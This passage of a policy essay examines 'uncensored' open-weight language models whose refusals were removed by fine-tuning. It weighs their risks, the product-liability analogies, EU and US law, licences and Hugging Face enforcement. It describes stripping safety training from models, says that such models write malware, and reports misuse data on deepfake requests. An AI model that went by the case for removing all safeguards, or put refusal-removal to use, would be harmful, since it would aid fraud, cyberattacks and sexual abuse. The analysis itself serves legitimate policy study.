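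In this made-up example, the strong model with its refusals intact gives about eight times as much dangerous help as the small model with its refusals removed. Publishing a capable official model can therefore matter more than removing the refusals from a weak one. So far most uncensored models are fairly weak. 10a Labs found that the most common size was between 3 and 8 billion weights, which accounted for 41 percent of the total.

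The stronger open models are catching up with closed ones, and the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* put them less than a year behind. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026. British and American government testers had evaluated the hosted version on a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, and it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American systems. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, its guardrails didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits. An uncensored Kimi K3 would therefore add less cybersecurity risk than one might expect, because the official model already makes such attempts.

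Some defenders of open models accept that models' hacking abilities make their case harder. The researcher Nathan Lambert wrote Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* in April 2026, after Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. He notes that earlier fears about AI disinformation came and went, but he considers cybersecurity a large source of uncertainty. He asks how much of the most important software people can fix during a few months of private access to such a model, and what will never get fixed.

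Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models has already made the debate over limiting access irrelevant. He cites a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that AI is increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats.

Kapoor and Narayanan draw a similar conclusion in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay for the Knight Institute. They argue that if restrictions gain only a few months, governments should focus on making hospitals, schools and power grids harder to attack. For biology they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biological materials, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They admit that the transition won't be smooth and that limiting access might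 help in the short run. Their recommendations reduce the harm from every model, with or without refusals, but depend on defences that they say governments have been slow to fund.

At this level of ability, refusals protect least where the danger is greatest, because the people most likely to attack a power grid are also the most likely to remove a refusal. That is a reason to doubt refusals, but critics of open release conclude from the same fact that developers shouldn't publish the most capable weights at all. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reviews the evidence on how cheaply people remove safety training as part of its case for limits on access and capability. Defenders who rely on the ease of removal have to explain why it favours publishing a strong model without refusals over not publishing it.

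One possible middle position separates values from abilities. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that alignment often depends on context and preference, while controls on capability should be hard limits that hold even when someone tries to get around them. Developers could impose these limits through the training data, changes to the weights or guardrails on the finished system. Training data is the most interesting option for open models, because nobody can unlock knowledge that the model never learned. A deployer could then choose all the rules about murder scenes and politics, using a model with little knowledge of how to make pathogens.

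This would suit Hartford's first reason quite well, since people disagree far more about erotic fiction than about nerve gas. His method leaves the pretrained model's knowledge in place, so whoever trains that model decides what dangerous knowledge it has. The approach would make the model less useful to the biologist and the security team, because the knowledge they need overlaps with what an attacker needs. It is also far from ready. *Guardrails Under Test* describes building limits so deeply into a model that nobody can remove them without ruining it as an unsolved problem, and no developer of open models has publicly shown a convincing solution.

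## Who is responsible when nobody adds safeguards?

Premise 6 covers the cases that the other premises miss, where neither the model nor its deployer sets limits. In those cases, whoever uses the model is responsible for the result. On the page for WizardLM-13B-Uncensored, QuixiAI warns that such a model "has no guardrails" and that users are responsible for what they do with it, as they are with "any dangerous object such as a knife, gun, lighter, or car". QuixiAI adds that publishing what the model writes is the same as publishing it yourself.

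Few critics would deny that a fraudster who has Dolphin write phishing emails is guilty of fraud. But the argument depends on the stronger claim that the user's responsibility leaves none for the maker or the deployer, which doesn't follow. A drunk driver is to blame for a crash, but if the seat belts failed, the carmaker is also partly responsible for the injuries.

### Knives, guns, lighters and cars

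Most of QuixiAI's examples count against the stronger claim. Since 1994, American rules have required disposable lighters to be child-resistant, meaning that at least 85 percent of a test group of children under five must fail to light them. Adults can often disable the mechanism, but researchers at the Consumer Product Safety Commission later estimated that the rule had cut fires started by children under five by 58 percent. Parents were just as responsible for their lighters before 1994, but changing the default design still prevented fires.

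Cars have to meet crash standards, and drivers need licences and usually insurance. Many countries license gun owners. American gunmakers have unusual protection from lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, but only because Congress passed a law in 2005 that blocks most of them. Knives best support Hartford's side, since a kitchen knife has no safety catch and hardly anyone thinks it should.

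For the later Dolphin 3.0, Hartford and colleagues compare the model to "a knife, gun, fire, car, or the internet". The lighter is no longer on the list, and the two additions, fire and the internet, have no manufacturer, whereas a model does.

A better comparison for defenders is with general-purpose tools and published knowledge. Nobody expects a word processor to block threats, or a chemistry textbook's publisher to vet its readers. American law also protects publishers. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia and ate poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product, so the publisher wasn't strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness). The court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software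 that fails might be a product too.

A language model falls between the textbook and the chart. It contains published knowledge, but it also answers a particular person's question and can adjust the answer when they explain what went wrong. The comparison with a book is therefore stronger for a pretrained model than for the instruct models that Hartford publishes.

All these comparisons also assume that the user harms somebody else. 404 Media's reporter insisted on an answer about suicide, and in a real case the person at risk would have been the user. A visitor to a public site that runs the model has probably never seen the model's page, and it isn't obvious whether the "you" who takes responsibility on that page is the visitor or the company running the site.

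### When is a warning enough?

The makers can say that they warned people. Philosophers and courts have long considered whether a warning is enough when the makers can foresee that many people will ignore it, and they have given the makers some support.

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free and deliberate act by someone who means to do harm normally breaks the chain of causation leading back to earlier actors. This principle covers the fraudster quite well, but not a hobbyist who connects Dolphin to a messaging app and never thinks about a filter, because the hobbyist doesn't intend harm.

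Two American cases about missing safety equipment are closer to composable alignment, though both concern physical machines and neither binds a court considering software. In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp.* (1972), a young worker had crushed his hand in a punch press sold without a guard, which buyers customarily installed themselves. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that expecting somebody else to add the guard didn't excuse the manufacturer if it could feasibly have fitted one. The court was unwilling to leave safety to the "haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser".

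*Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999) went the other way. A reversing school bus had injured a driver at a depot, and her employer had chosen not to buy the optional reversing alarm. New York's highest court found for the manufacturer and set out when a maker may leave a safety feature to the buyer:

1. The buyer knows the product well and knows that the feature is available.
2. The product is reasonably safe without the feature in some normal uses.
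3. The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of going without it.

A security team running Dolphin inside its own network would meet all three conditions. Someone who installs it through Ollama with a single command, without reading its page, may fail the first and third. Another difference from the bus case is that Thomas Built offered an alarm, while Dolphin's makers advise deployers on its pages to write their own rules and offer no tested safety layer there. Publishing an adapter or a set of MOSAIC's trained vectors beside the model would take the makers some work, but it would leave the deployer just as free to choose.

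The reasoning in *Bexiga* also depends on the guard being suitable for the machine's normal uses. A refusal to write murder scenes is unsuitable because novelists need such scenes, but a refusal to produce sexual material about children is suitable because no lawful deployer needs such material. A maker who follows *Bexiga* would therefore keep a few refusals but could remove the rest.

How much misuse a maker can foresee depends partly on the evidence, and some recent evidence is grim. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, posted a dummy image-editing tool on Hugging Face and collected people's requests without generating any images. According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, the tool received 1,081 submissions within a week. Its page hadn't advertised sexual uses, but 73 percent of the submissions were sexual, and 83 percent of those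 asked it to undress the person in the picture. About 6.7 percent of the sexual requests, or roughly 50, targeted a minor.

AI Forensics also found that only 3 percent of the Spaces it audited (pages where people can try a model) checked their output. Its lead researcher, Paul Bouchaud, says in IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes* that only developers can add safeguards there and that "most of them do not". This is about the closest anyone has come to the count that premise 5 needs. But it concerns image tools, and people who use text models may want different things. Many Spaces are also demonstrations whose creators may not think of themselves as running a service. Still, a maker who reads these figures can't easily claim to be surprised when deployers leave the safeguards out.

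Holding the user responsible also requires somebody to find the user. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for members of the European Parliament. They found such material linked to 50 of the 720 members, 46 of them women. They object that EU rules act only after the harm and rely on victims to find and report the images. Among other remedies, they propose a British-style "failure to prevent" liability for the supply chain around deepfakes, such as app stores, payment providers and hosts. Under Britain's bribery law, for example, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent it. A similar rule for model makers would give them a defence if they had taken reasonable precautions, so they wouldn't be liable for every crime committed with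 their models.

### Fine-tuners under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, meaning anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Supplying it free of charge still counts if it is part of a commercial activity, and so does supplying it from outside the EU. Someone who uploads their model to a repository such as Hugging Face is its provider.

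Hartford modified models that others had developed, a situation the European Commission (2025) covers in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A modifier becomes the provider of the new model only if the change significantly alters its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing trained the original, the threshold for an ordinary model is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²².

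Hartford's estimate for the smallest WizardLM-Uncensored was 26 hours on four A100 chips. Each can do at most about 312 trillion operations a second in the usual format for training, so the run used no more than

4 × 26 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

That is less than half a percent of the threshold. Editing the refusals out of a finished model generally takes far less compute. The test measures how much compute the modifier used, which is a poor guide to how far the model's refusals have changed. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the threshold, calls it primarily forward-looking and says its approach may change.

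The most capable models might be an exception. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, and a regulator could argue that removing such a model's refusals significantly changes that risk, however little computing the removal took. But under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third mark, which leaves little room for this argument. A modifier who did become the provider of such a model would have to notify the Commission, then assess and reduce the risks.

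Being the provider of an ordinary model wouldn't oblige Hartford to put refusals back. A provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and someone who modifies a model has these duties only for the modification. Open-source releases are exempt from the documentation duties, and their makers outside the EU need not appoint a representative there, unless the model has systemic risk. To qualify, a maker must publish the weights and the information people need to use them, charge nothing, and choose a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The Commission still allows proportionate licence terms against uses that seriously threaten public safety or fundamental rights, so a maker of uncensored models could forbid those uses without losing the exemption.

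A company that builds a chatbot on Dolphin and offers it in the EU may become the provider of an AI system under the AI Act, which is a separate role from providing the model. The heaviest duties for systems cover high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and those duties don't apply yet. The provider of an ordinary chatbot mainly has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The Act has no general rule that a chatbot must refuse dangerous requests, so a company that skips the safeguards may not be breaking the Act.

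The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. But its guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. The court does not appear to have ruled on fine-tuners.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is closer to Hartford's view. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable if the product is defective. A hobbyist could therefore publish an uncensored model without liability under the directive, while a company that put it in a children's tutor might have to compensate an injured child. Courts will still have to decide whether the directive covers a model's answers, because its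 preamble says information as such isn't a product.

### The United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts haven't settled whether software is a product. The best-known case about a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought in Florida after her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge let product liability claims over the design of the Character.AI app go ahead. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

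The general American rule on components favours fine-tuners. The supplier of a component that isn't itself defective is liable for the finished product only if it took a substantial part in integrating the component and the integration caused the defect. Hartford, for example, took no part in building Muah.AI, which runs on Dolphin. An injured person would have to argue that a model without refusals is defective in itself, and a defender would reply that the model is meant to have no refusals and is described that way on its page. No court appears to have ruled on either argument in a case about an uncensored model.

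State laws on frontier AI don't cover small fine-tuners. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Hartford's training run used about one 850,000th of the threshold number of operations. The statute counts the original training together with later fine-tuning, so it is less clear whether it covers someone who fine-tunes an open model already above the threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also targets large developers.

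### What the licences forbid

A licence can impose conditions that the law doesn't. Some developers attach an acceptable use policy, which Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) defines as a developer's rules on how people can and can't use its model. Meta's policy for Llama forbids uses such as terrorism, child exploitation and writing malware, and its licence extends those terms to models built on Llama. Apache 2.0, which covers many models from Mistral and Qwen, has no such list. A deployer may therefore have to accept Meta's rules to use a Dolphin model built on Llama, but almost none to use one built on an Apache 2.0 model, though both answer much the same requests.

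Meta's rules mostly concern what people do with a model. Its policy for Llama 3.2 also forbids removing safety measures, which would seem to cover anyone who edits out the refusals. The ban wouldn't apply to a maker who starts from a pretrained version, as Hartford did with Llama 3.1, because that version hasn't had safety training.

The licence breaches that Lin and colleagues found among web services can also be counted by model. Of the 98 uncensored open models behind those services, 25 (25.5 percent) had licences that barred commercial use, compared with 9 of about 75 ordinary open models in the same services. The count of 25 may be low, because the licences of about ten other uncensored models were unknown. These counts cover only commercial terms. Lin and colleagues didn't count how many services broke an acceptable use policy, and they classed the licences of 44 of the uncensored models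 as unrestricted.

Normally, only the owner of the licensed rights can enforce a licence, and a person harmed by a model usually can't. To enforce it, the owner also has to know who is using the model. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* points out that third parties who host a copy may not require the login that the original host does, so people can download it without anyone tracking them.

### What Hugging Face forbids

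Hugging Face is in a stronger position than Meta, because it can delete a file or close an account. Lin and colleagues say that uploading an uncensored model violates the site's content policy, but the published wording is less clear. The policy bans sexual content involving minors and sexual content made without consent. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, also quotes a ban on content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code" in its *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. None of these categories mentions a lack of refusals. Dolphin will write malware on request, but so will some ordinary models, and a ban on every model able to do so would remove much of what the site hosts.

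GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools* bans projects designed for or encouraging certain abuses, including sexual material about children and extremist propaganda. GitHub judges projects by such things as how their authors configure and market them. Under that rule, a general model with no refusals is probably acceptable, but the same model marketed as a way to make such material isn't.

Enforcement at Hugging Face has depended mostly on complaints. The company's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) said that Hugging Face would step into disputes between users and repository owners "only when necessary". The clearest test involved image models. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had moved these models from Civitai, which had banned them under pressure from payment processors. More than a week later,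 they were still up. After Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* supplied a list of addresses, Hugging Face removed only some of the models and didn't ban the most prolific uploaders.

Deleting a model from Hugging Face would also leave copies elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found about a third of the uncensored models they studied on five other hosting sites.

European governments have reacted mainly to the image tools. The Commission said it was examining AI Forensics' findings. The EU's ban on AI services that undress people without their consent starts in early December, according to *Hugging Face*, a July 2026 report on the Swiss news site persoenlich.com. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover misuse of open-weight models too. The ban concerns images, so it wouldn't affect a text model such as Dolphin.

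Australia has gone further than the others in making the uploader responsible. Its online safety regulator, eSafety, warned Hugging Face that Australians were using models from the site to make child sexual abuse material, and Hugging Face then changed its terms for all account holders. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes the new rule as it stood in August 2026. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face must enforce the rule when it learns of a breach, and companies that fail to comply with Australia's standards face penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

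This rule contradicts premise 6, because it gives the maker a duty before any user has done anything. It does not define an appropriate step. A maker might argue that a warning on the model's page is enough, but a regulator could reply that deleting every refusal, including those on these two subjects, increases the risk that uploaders must minimise under the rule. A maker could avoid this dispute by keeping the refusals on those two subjects and removing the others. Nobody appears to have tested the rule on an uncensored text model, and thousands of these models remain on the site.
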